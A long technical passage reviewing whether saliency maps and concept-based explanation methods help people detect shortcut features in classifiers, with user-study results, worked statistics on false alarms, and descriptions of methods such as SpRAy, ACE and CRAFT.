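Nobody told the students about the snow, but the images contained strong hints. The classifier got eight of the ten right, and its two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The presence or absence of snow matched all ten predictions, while the animal matched only eight. Twelve students had noticed this pattern, or at least suspected it, before they saw an explanation. Some of the others may have noticed it just by looking at the same images again, which the study can't rule out because it had no control group that looked twice without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues also didn't include a classifier that ignored the background, so we can't tell how many students would have blamed the background when it didn't matter.

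*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes another type of test, in which people choose between two models, only one of which has a bug. Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a test with crowdworkers and two versions of the newsgroup classifier. One was trained on the original posts, and the other on posts with many of the misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on the original test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on pages from other websites (57.3% against 69.0%). When the workers saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, they were good at choosing the one that generalised better.

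In a follow-up experiment, crowdworkers with no training in machine learning looked at the worse classifier's explanations and marked the words they thought it shouldn't use. Nobody had told them which words were misleading. The researchers then retrained the classifier without the marked words. Three rounds of this, with less than 11 minutes of work in total, produced a classifier that did much better on the other websites.

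These results are more encouraging than those of the blinded study, and they involve shortcuts that were already in the data. But the workers knew they were looking for words to remove, and "Posting" is easy to read and obviously unrelated to religion. A bright patch on an X-ray requires more interpretation. The engineer also has no cleaner network to compare with her own, and nobody has told her that her network contains anything to remove.

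### Predicting the model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky-and-wolf experiment with 242 crowdworkers and a stricter measure. They didn't ask participants whether they trusted the model. Instead, participants had to predict its answers:

1. The participant studies five images with the model's predictions and one type of explanation.
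2. The participant predicts the model's answers on seven new images, without explanations.
3. The participant repeats both steps twice more with new images.

A participant who has understood that the model looks for snow should do well in step 2 even when the model is wrong about the animal. The usefulness of an explanation is the ratio

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct prediction of the model's answer, after training with explanations})}{\Pr(\text{correct prediction of the model's answer, after training without them})}.$$

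One control group saw no explanations. Another saw maps that highlight whatever stands out visually in an image and do not depend on the model. The second control is important because any picture might make people pay closer attention.

Colin and colleagues ran the same experiment with two families of leaves that are hard to tell apart by shape, and with two species of fox that a ResNet-50 often confuses. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the third session, where guessing would give 50%. (Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes.)

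| Training with | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Maps unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. For Grad-CAM, the utility in the third session was 84.1/62.9, or about 1.34. These results are good evidence that people can learn a shortcut from saliency maps without being told about it. They also show that a second look does not fully explain the gain in the original study.

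However, these participants also had a hint that the engineer does not get. The model had misclassified half of the husky and wolf images they saw. Colin and colleagues chose the images this way so that people who simply identified the animal would score only 50%. But a model that is wrong about half of the animals is obviously using something else, and the participants only had to find out what.

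Half of the fox images were also misclassified, yet none of the methods helped, so errors alone aren't enough to make explanations useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a saliency map shows only a location. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. Snow and hospital tags are easier to identify because their location is almost enough to recognize them. A blurred background is harder, since a map that highlights the background doesn't show that the blur matters.

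*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis that includes this experiment, concludes that attribution methods are sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Even the claim about simple settings may be too general. Colin and colleagues mention another study in which experimenters generated the images and asked users to identify the features that biased a model. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped users more than no explanation.

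The experiment also gives a reason not to replace user studies with automatic scores. The methods that scored best on a deletion metric weren't the most useful to people. If anything, methods with higher scores tended to be slightly less useful.

### Looking for planted words

Users can give a deployment rating or make a prediction without saying what the shortcut is. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) asked nine graduate students who worked on language processing or machine learning to say what it was.

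The researchers planted words in film reviews and trained BERT to classify the reviews as positive or negative. In one version, positive reviews contained one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious". In another, names in positive reviews came from a list of six common first names. In the third, male pronouns appeared only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. In the test reviews, the planted words no longer predicted the label.

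Each student did three tasks, each with a different explanation method and a different kind of planted word. In each task, the student was given ten reviews that the model had misclassified and had to name the words that were misleading it. The student could also type in new texts to see how the model responded.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Average queries to the model | Average time |
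|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 min |
| Integrated gradients on the review itself | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 min |
| Highlighted words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 min |

Most students gave up early with the plain ranking. It showed them whole reviews, and they had to work out for themselves what the reviews had in common.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues propose the third method and call the results promising. The students didn't know which words to look for, so this test was more demanding than confirming a suspicion. But they knew much more than the engineer does. The researchers had told them that the presence or absence of specific words was correlated with the label, so they knew there was a shortcut and that it consisted of words. They also saw only reviews that the model got wrong. Despite this help, they found less than half of what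 they were looking for with the best method.

With nine attempts per method, the percentages are rough. It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed to the students' success. The students who used the best method queried the model most often, and each query let them run a small counterfactual test of their own. The study had no group that could query the model without seeing explanations, so we don't know how many words students would have found by querying alone.

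### Why people stop looking

In the more favourable studies, participants could see the model make mistakes or knew that it had a fault. Müller's review suggests that this matters more generally. When the task was to understand a model, saliency maps often helped more with incorrect predictions than with correct ones. In the studies that found this difference, the maps didn't help with correct predictions, or even did harm. Colin and colleagues' experiment with foxes is an exception, because the maps didn't help with the model's mistakes.

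People also draw the wrong conclusions from correct predictions. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) observed 18 machine-learning practitioners looking for faults in an image classifier, using an interface with several kinds of explanation. One finding, as Müller summarises it, is that people tend to assume the features a model uses are relevant if the prediction is correct and irrelevant if it is wrong. This assumption makes a shortcut harder to notice, because whatever the map highlights on a correctly graded X-ray will look like a good reason for the grade.

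Two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs, but some identified the wrong ones because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to accept it too readily. According to Müller, practitioners who had found an apparent problem in a few examples sometimes stopped looking for other problems. Suppose the engineer notices bright pixels along the edge of several X-rays and decides that the network is sensitive to how the images were cropped. That is a plausible fault to report, but if she stops there, she won't find the tag.

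Confirmation bias can also make people accept a prediction because the explanation looks reasonable. In *HIVE* (2021), participants who saw explanations tended to believe the model's predictions even when the predictions were wrong. The study compared their responses with chance, not with those of people who saw no explanation, so they may have trusted the model even without explanations. However, Müller cites several studies in which saliency maps increased agreement with a model's predictions without making people more accurate.

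Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found a similar pattern among 136 participants who judged a model's answers to questions about a text. Participants who were more satisfied with the explanations, and who trusted the model more, tended to do worse. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that distrusting the model helped because half of its answers were wrong, so the correlation might be weaker for a more accurate model. Participants rated integrated gradients lowest for helpfulness and quality, yet those who used them performed best, although the differences in performance between the groups weren't significant. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge a saliency map by whether it matches their own idea of what is relevant.

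This habit could help the engineer if the map highlighted only the tag, because that would clash with what she expects. But if the map also highlights the joint and a few other places, she will find the joint she expected to see and may dismiss the rest as noise.

If the engineer were warned about the tag, she would look for evidence about it, and confirmation bias would lead her to the right answer if the network relies on it. The risk is that she could also conclude that a network relies on the tag when it does not. The blinded study shows no sign of this with SmoothGrad, where warned participants gave the normal model a 4, one point more than the warned control group did. But Müller describes another study in which saliency maps helped people recognise that a model relied on an artefact, but were less helpful for establishing that it did not.

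Müller found the most consistent benefits of saliency maps in studies of bug and bias detection. Of the 47 studies that compared the maps with no explanation, 55% reported some benefit, 70% some null result and 30% some harm, with some studies counted in more than one group. These figures are weak evidence about professional users, because at least 62% of all the studies in the review used laypeople and only 6% used AI experts.

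Balayn and colleagues also interviewed practitioners about how they work. They typically formed a hypothesis from a single image and checked it on others. Some wanted a statistical summary instead, for example that the model looked at a cactus in 80% of the images it classified as a gila woodpecker. Balayn and colleagues recommend interactive tools that guide the user through such checks. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) also see static explanations as a problem. A summary for Grade 2 could show the engineer that lettering is bright on almost every X-ray with that grade, even if she had dismissed it on the first one she opened. But a person or program would have to recognise the lettering as a feature worth counting.

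## How does the number of possible shortcuts change what an explanation is worth?

The engineer's hospital tag appears on every Grade 2 X-ray, so she will probably see it in one of the first ten images she opens. Other shortcuts are much rarer. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, describe one in ImageNet, where many training photographs of the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if a third of the cartons had the watermark, it would appear in only about one photograph in 3,000. Even so, when Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on all of ImageNet's validation photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

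### Searching through saliency maps

Discovering a shortcut from saliency maps takes three things. The user has to inspect an image that contains the signal, the map has to highlight the signal, and the user has to recognise the highlighted feature as a fault. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the images contain the signal and the user inspects $n$ images at random. Let $h$ be the chance that the map highlights the signal, and $r$ the chance that the user then recognises it. The chance of discovery is

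$$P = \left[1 - (1-p)^n\right] \cdot h \cdot r.$$

These numbers are illustrative. If a signal appears in one of every 3,000 images, a random sample of 300 includes it 9.5% of the time. With $h = 0.7$ and $r = 0.5$, the chance of discovering the signal is about 3%.

A user who already knows about the watermark starts from an image that has it and looks straight at the lettering. Her chance of seeing it highlighted therefore depends only on $h$ and is 70%, more than 20 times that of a user who doesn't know about the watermark but has the same explanation method. Most of the difference comes from knowing which image to open.

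The formula assumes that a user who overlooks the signal once will overlook it every time, perhaps because she takes the bright patch for noise. If each new image gave her a fresh chance to notice it, her chance of finding the signal would be $1 - (1 - p\,h\,r)^n$. For the rare watermark this is still only 3.4%, since she would hardly ever see it twice. The assumption matters more for the engineer's tag. If a fifth of her X-rays have tags, ten maps give her a 31% chance if she keeps overlooking what she missed once, and 52% if each image gives her a fresh chance. In the first case, more maps would never raise her chance above 35%.

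She will also find false leads, since saliency maps can highlight a tag that a network ignores. If one map in 20 had a bright patch that looked suspicious for no good reason, 300 maps would give her 15 false leads and a 3% chance of a real one.

### Choosing which images to explain

A user can improve these odds by inspecting the model's errors. A shortcut causes errors when it points to the wrong class, so images with a misleading signal should be more common among the errors than in the whole dataset.

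Another dataset from Li and colleagues, UrbanCars, gives an idea of how much more common. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training data, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. A sedan in an alley next to a fire plug is typical, and a sedan on a forest road next to a cow is rare. These are the results for a ResNet-50 with standard training:

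| What matches the car | Share of images | Accuracy | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and object | 90.25% | 99.2% | 31% |
| Object only | 4.75% | 82.3% | 35% |
| Background only | 4.75% | 86.4% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.25% | 28.4% | 7% |

The 99.2% and the last column follow from the other figures and the overall accuracy of 97.6%. Pictures with at least one misleading cue make up less than 10% of the data but 69% of the errors. The rarest group is about 30 times as common among the errors as among all images. If the same were true of a signal found in one in 3,000 images, one error in 100 would contain it. Then 300 maps of errors would have a 95% chance of including the signal, and the chance of discovering it would rise from 3% to 33%.

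Confident errors may be an even better choice, because a strong shortcut can lead the model to score the wrong class much higher, while a car that is hard to classify will tend to get similar scores for both classes. The UrbanCars figures don't show how much choosing them would help.

However, if the network gets every tagged X-ray right, the engineer would never see the tag by looking only at errors. She would do better to look at the network's most confident predictions. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares a model's troublesome examples with its most confident correct ones.

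### Testing a thousand concepts

With a concept-based method, the engineer doesn't have to notice anything in a picture. She can take a long list of concepts and test them all. Suppose she has 1,000 candidates and tests each of them against the five grades, again as an illustration. That makes 5,000 tests. If only one combination of concept and grade is a real shortcut and the others have no effect, testing at the 5% level produces about 250 false alarms. With 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real one, the share of flags that are real is about

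$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 250} \approx 0.3\%.$$

The flags may still save her some work. If the false alarms are independent, they fall on about 226 of the 1,000 concepts. If a counterfactual test takes ten minutes per concept, checking the flagged concepts would take about 38 hours, compared with 167 hours for the whole list, but she would have a 20% risk of missing the shortcut.

She could also demand stronger evidence before flagging anything. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00001 and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The cost is power. If the test statistic follows a normal distribution, 80% power at the 5% level means that the real effect is about 2.80 standard errors from zero. The corrected threshold is 4.42 standard errors, so the power becomes

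$$\Phi(2.80 - 4.42) \approx 5\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. She has got rid of the false alarms and almost certainly lost the shortcut too. To get back to 80% power she would need about 3.5 times as much independent data.

A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) does this for concepts, counting a flag as false if the concept is unimportant for the prediction. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05\,k/5{,}000$, so the threshold relaxes as more tests succeed. With a single real shortcut, it hardly relaxes, and the power stays near 5%. With 100 real effects of the same strength, the power would be about 17%, but most of those effects would presumably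 come from legitimate concepts such as a worn joint.

*Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) compares this kind of search to screening genes for a disease. It calculates a p-value for each candidate by counting the reference directions with a TCAV score at least as high. This takes extra computation, because a p-value of 0.00001 requires at least 100,000 reference scores. With 500 scores, the smallest nonzero p-value is 0.002.

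### What TCAV's significance test corrects for

TCAV's own significance test is a t-test of whether the average score over some 500 runs differs from 0.5. This guards against meaningless concept vectors, but not against the false alarms that come from testing many concepts. Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction for only two hypotheses, so at the 5% level the threshold is 0.025 however many concepts, classes and layers the user tries. In the example with 5,000 tests, the engineer would still get about 125 false alarms.

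That assumes each test has its intended error rate. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tried TCAV on pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated: colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks. TCAV's t-test found a significant effect every time, with or without a correction for multiple testing. One reason may be that 500 runs make the average very precise. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, the standard error is $0.1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.0045$, and an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

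Pfau and colleagues propose a stricter test, which shuffles the labels of the concept images to see what scores noise would produce. With a different sensitivity score, it flagged 5% of the colour tests and 13% of the texture tests, and none after a Bonferroni correction. With TCAV's own score, it still flagged 60% of the texture tests, so the results also depend on the choice of score. The experiments were small, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the network ignores the colour of an apron.

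Adebayo and colleagues saw no false alarms from TCAV on their normal models. But they compared whole sets of scores for only a handful of concepts, which is a much easier test than searching through a thousand concepts.

Collecting more example images doesn't solve the problem either. A TCAV score tallies yes-or-no votes, one per image. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a concept has almost no influence, tiny changes in the concept vector can flip these votes. More examples make the vector more stable, but the votes can remain as unpredictable as a coin toss. Most concepts on a long list probably have little influence, so two runs of the same search could flag different ones. Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote.

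### Several shortcuts at once

The examples so far contain a single shortcut, but UrbanCars has two, and the network relies on both. Li and colleagues tried to remove them one at a time, using four training methods that need labels for the shortcut. Given labels only for the background, all four methods reduced the loss of accuracy on unusual backgrounds but increased the loss on unusual objects. With labels only for the object, the reverse happened. In the worst case, accuracy on pictures with an unusual background was 60.2 percentage points below the overall accuracy, up from 15.4 points before the repair.

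Li and colleagues conclude that mitigating one shortcut makes a model rely more on others. Alavi has a different explanation for at least part of this. In his simplified linear model, every cue casts a weighted vote, and the prediction is right if the votes for the correct class outweigh the rest. Give the car a weight of 1.2, the background 1.5 and the object 1. On a picture where only the background is misleading, the total is

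$$1.2 - 1.5 + 1 = 0.7,$$

so the prediction is right. Now remove the network's reliance on the object. The total falls to $1.2 - 1.5 = -0.3$, and the prediction is wrong, although the weight of the background hasn't changed. The object had been making up for the background by accident.

Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst-off group of images. The UrbanCars results fit this, since accuracy on pictures where both cues were misleading improved in all eight experiments with labels for one shortcut. The order of repair also matters. If the engineer of the toy network removed the background first, the car's 1.2 would outweigh the object's 1 in every picture, and she would not need to remove the object.

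A counterfactual test can also miss two shortcuts if it changes only one at a time. Suppose the background and the object have weights of 0.7 each, and both match the car in every available picture. Replacing either one with a misleading version leaves a score of 1.2, so no prediction changes. Replacing both gives $1.2 - 1.4 = -0.2$, and the prediction is wrong. A user who tested one cue at a time and counted changed predictions would conclude that the model relies on neither. But the model's score falls each time, so Alavi ranks cues by the change in the score instead.

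When a model has more shortcuts, a user searching with saliency maps is more likely to find at least one but less likely to find them all. If a model has three shortcuts and the user has an independent 33% chance of finding each, she will find at least one 70% of the time and all three about 4% of the time. Practitioners sometimes stop looking once they have found a plausible fault. Those who repair it and keep looking need to compute new explanations, because the repair changes the model.

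### What no correction can fix

A statistical correction sets how strong the evidence for a concept has to be, but it can't add a concept to the list of candidates. If "hospital tag" isn't among the engineer's 1,000 candidates, the power to detect it is zero at any threshold.

Signals without a location or a name are hard to find with either saliency maps or a list of concepts. A blurred background or a type of scanner doesn't look like anything in particular on a saliency map, so $r$ may be close to zero however many maps the user inspects. She is also unlikely to list such a signal as a concept, and listing it may not be enough, since TCAV failed to reveal the blurred background even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it specifically.

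Even a test that made no mistakes would flag every concept the network uses, including the legitimate ones. If the network used 40 concepts and one of them was spurious, the engineer would get 40 correct flags and would have to use her knowledge of knees and hospitals to pick out the spurious one. Alavi cites a proof that shortcuts can't, in general, be identified from training data without outside information, because two causal accounts can fit the same data but differ on which feature will keep predicting the label. If the tag and the worn joint always occur together, the X-rays can't show which one will still accompany Grade 2 at the next hospital.

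### The impossibility theorems

All this arithmetic assumes that a flag is at least some evidence of a shortcut. How much evidence depends on how often the method flags real and unreal ones:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}.$$

In the concept example, the ratio is $0.8/0.05 = 16$, so a flag raises the odds from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 300. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that the ratio can't be guaranteed to exceed 1. A flag might then leave the odds unchanged, and a stricter threshold would not help, because the theorem covers every rule for reading the scores.

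The theorem applies to complete and linear methods when the user asks how the model behaves near the input, has only the scores, and can't rule out any model in a flexible class. Two one-feature models can both have an output that is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, even if one is flat around the input and the other is steep there. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, so any rule that uses only this score must flag both with the same probability $q$. Its sensitivity is then at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1 - q$, so the two add up to no more than 1. With several features, linearity makes it possible to change the model's response to one of them without changing the scores of the rest.

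Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to spurious features in a corollary. The engineer can't safely infer from a high SHAP score for the tag that a small change to it would affect the grade, or from a low score that it wouldn't. But the theorem concerns the least favourable models in the class, and her model came from ordinary training. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, SHAP put more attribution on planted marks than chance would, so its scores can be informative in practice, though this isn't guaranteed.

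*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds the theorem unsurprising, interpreting it to mean that a linear explanation can't capture a very complicated model. It argues that attribution already fails on simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. But the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues describe also occurs in simple models, such as the earlier example $|x - 1|$, which consists of two straight lines and got no credit at $x = 2$.

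Later work extends the negative result to other methods and shows when it stops applying. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study models of tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might label other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both results hold for any finite number of explanations, so 300 maps would provide no more of a guarantee than one.

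The same explanations become informative if the user knows the model is simple enough. Suppose the gradient at the input is 2 and the slope never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. Moving the feature by 0.5 must change the output by 1, give or take 0.125. Without a limit on the curvature, the gradient would not constrain the output at any other point. Günther and colleagues add that the lack of a guarantee may not be a big problem when people use explanations for exploration or debugging. The engineer's search fits that description, provided she checks whatever she finds.

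### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model instead of using an explanation. This requires a specific question, such as "Does the output change by at least 0.01 if these ten pixels change by up to 0.05?" The user has to specify the pixels, the size of the change and the effect that would worry her. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about $3 \times 10^{40}$ different sets of ten pixels, so she can't try them all.

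She could test something coarser, such as whether covering any patch of 16 by 16 pixels changes the output. There are only 196 such patches if they don't overlap, so this takes a fraction of a second. This is the occlusion method, and it produces a saliency map, on which she again has to recognise the tag among the patches that matter for good reasons. Signals such as a blurred background or the type of scanner also wouldn't fit into a single patch. To test whether hospital tags change the grade, she needs a person or program to suggest them.

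## Can explanation methods propose candidate shortcuts themselves?

A program could search the network's behaviour on the whole dataset and give the engineer a short list of possible shortcuts to check, so that she doesn't have to think of hospital tags herself. Some methods group similar saliency maps, others split the network's activations into recurring concepts, and others group its errors. A person still has to recognise which items on the list are spurious.

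### Clustering saliency maps

The best-known shortcut in this literature is a source tag on photographs of horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found it in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) The classifier recognised horses well, but on some photographs its saliency map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained the tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident that it saw a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A neural network tested on the same horse photographs relied on the horse and rider instead, and removing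 the tag hardly affected it.

The researchers first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps. They then developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to automate the search:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image of a class. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. The pixel scores add up to the output.
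2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how many distinct groups there are.
5. Show the groups to a person.

In its simplest form, spectral clustering starts from a matrix $W$ of similarities between maps and a diagonal matrix $D$ of the row sums of $W$. If the maps formed $k$ groups with no similarity between groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues of $D - W$ would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so these eigenvalues are small, and a jump after the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue suggests $k$ groups.

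For horses, SpRAy produced four groups of maps. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other signs of riding. The other two highlighted the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares where the maps are bright. For the same reason, a tag that moved from image to image would be harder to group.

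The horse tag is a weak test of discovery because the researchers already knew about it. Their aeroplane result is better evidence because it involved a signal that nobody had planted or was looking for. The researchers had inspected the maps of all 20 classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong with the neural network's aeroplanes. SpRAy then revealed a group of maps that highlighted the image borders. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square, as the network required, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

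Clustering mainly helps a user choose which images to inspect. Someone who looks at one map from each of the four horse groups will see the tag, while someone who opens four horse photographs at random has about a 59% chance of seeing one ($1 - 0.8^4$). The engineer would gain less. Her tag is on every Grade 2 X-ray, so the maps would not form a separate group for it, and any Grade 2 map would show it equally well. Clustering also can't reveal a signal that the maps don't highlight.

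Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet because the original still required considerable manual analysis, especially with many classes. With four groups for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a person would have to look through 4,000 groups and judge each one. Some are debatable. For instance, a model that uses hurdles to recognize horses might be picking up helpful context, or it might fail on a horse in a field.

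### Extracting concepts from the model

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, remove TCAV's need for a person to choose the concepts and collect examples of them. Their method, ACE, does both automatically:

1. Take 50 images of one class and cut each into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments.
2. Resize every segment to the network's input size and record its activations.
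3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters by the similarity of their activations, then drop outliers and rare clusters.
4. Treat each remaining cluster as a concept and rank the concepts by their TCAV scores.

For ImageNet's basketball class, the top concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them, so the correlation was already in the data. The method found the jersey concept without anyone specifying it in advance.

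A hospital tag is a compact patch that looks different from bone, so ACE has a fair chance of isolating it on the engineer's Grade 2 X-rays. ACE would probably have discarded the horse tag, because it removes rare clusters. It keeps a cluster if the segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and there are more segments than images overall, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images. About ten of 50 horse photographs would have the tag, which is less than a quarter, so the cluster would need more than 100 segments. That is over ten from each tagged photograph, and a small tag is unlikely to produce that many.

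A blur is harder to find than a tag. Blurred grass and a blurred sofa differ in colour, so they may end up in different clusters. Enlarging a small segment also makes it look blurred, even if the original was sharp. And if a scanner makes every image of a class slightly brighter, all the segments share the change, so clustering within that class can't isolate it. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE handles only concepts that appear as groups of pixels. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) adds that the segmentation doesn't depend on the model, so the segments may not match anything the model detects.

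Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use square crops instead of segments and matrix factorisation instead of clusters. They also select images by the model's prediction, whether or not it is correct, because using only correct predictions could hide biases and failures. Let each row of $A$ hold the activations for one crop. The method looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

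$$A \approx U W^{\top}.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Suppose a layer has three units, a crop of lettering gives activations $(4, 0, 2)$, a crop of the joint gives $(0, 3, 3)$, and a crop with some of both gives $(2, 1, 2)$. All three are combinations of the concepts $(2, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. The lettering crop is twice the first concept, the joint crop is three times the second, and the mixed crop is their sum. In ACE, by contrast, each segment can belong to only one cluster.

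CRAFT ranks the concepts by how much the output varies when their amounts vary. It multiplies the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes the total Sobol index of the output $Y$,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the multipliers of all the other concepts. If the tag added 4 to the Grade 2 score, the joint added 1, and nothing else mattered, their indices would be $16/17$ and $1/17$. TCAV would give both concepts the same score.

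Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with Colin and colleagues' prediction task. In the third session with huskies and wolves, participants who had trained with CRAFT correctly predicted 95.5% of the model's answers, compared with 72.7% for ACE and 84.1% for Grad-CAM, the best of the attribution methods. CRAFT perhaps did better because a crop of snow is easier to interpret than a bright area on a photograph. Like the attribution methods, CRAFT did not help with the foxes, where participants scored 49.4%.

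A concept can also be easy to recognise without playing much part in the model's decision. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, note that this type of factorisation tries to reproduce the activations and ignores what the rest of the network does with them. They took images that a network had classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstruction, $UW^{\top}$. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, so the reconstruction had lost something that the network needed. A small tag could disappear in this way if it accounts for little of the variation in the activations but has a large effect on the output. FACE therefore adds a penalty for changes in the prediction:

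$$\min_{U, W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^{\top} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(h(A) \,\Vert\, h(UW^{\top})\right).$$

Here $h$ is the rest of the network, KL measures how far the predicted probabilities move, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With this change, accuracy stayed at 100% for all the classes compared.

In a review of these methods in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out that there is still no guarantee that one of the concepts will correspond to the shortcut. Somebody also has to inspect the concepts to find the right one. Once a user has a few suspicious images, the search is easier to automate. Pahde and colleagues train a concept vector $v$ on those images, rank the whole dataset by $v^{\top} a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation for image $x$, and have a person check the images at the top. They can then train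 a better vector on the corrected labels and repeat the process. An engineer who noticed lettering on three X-rays could quickly find the other X-rays with lettering this way.

### Ranking concepts by the model's errors

CRAFT ranks concepts by importance, so a legitimate concept such as a worn joint may rank as high as a spurious one such as a tag. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) try to rank spurious concepts above legitimate ones. They use the landbird and waterbird photographs, in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time in training. When a model misses a waterbird, the bird's features are still in the picture, so the missing evidence is more likely to be water, and adding the water concept should correct the error. When the model mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, there is often water in the picture, so removing the water concept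 should correct the error.

The method needs a frozen model and a labelled set of images that the model was not trained on, but no labels for the background:

1. For each class $y$, extract concepts by factorising activations, as CRAFT does.
2. Collect the images of class $y$ that the model missed ($\text{FN}_y$) and the images it wrongly assigned to $y$ ($\text{FP}_y$).
3. For each of these images, move the activations $a$ one step in the direction that reduces the loss $L$, giving $a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$, where $d$ is the step size. The weights of the model stay the same.
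4. Record which concepts are active before and after the step. Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if concept $k$ is active and 0 if it is not.
5. Rank the concepts by the average of two quantities, how often the step adds them to missed images and how often it removes them from wrongly assigned ones:

$$S_{y,k} = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{1}{|\text{FN}_y|}\sum_{\text{FN}_y} \left[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\right] + \frac{1}{|\text{FP}_y|}\sum_{\text{FP}_y} \left[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\right] \right).$$

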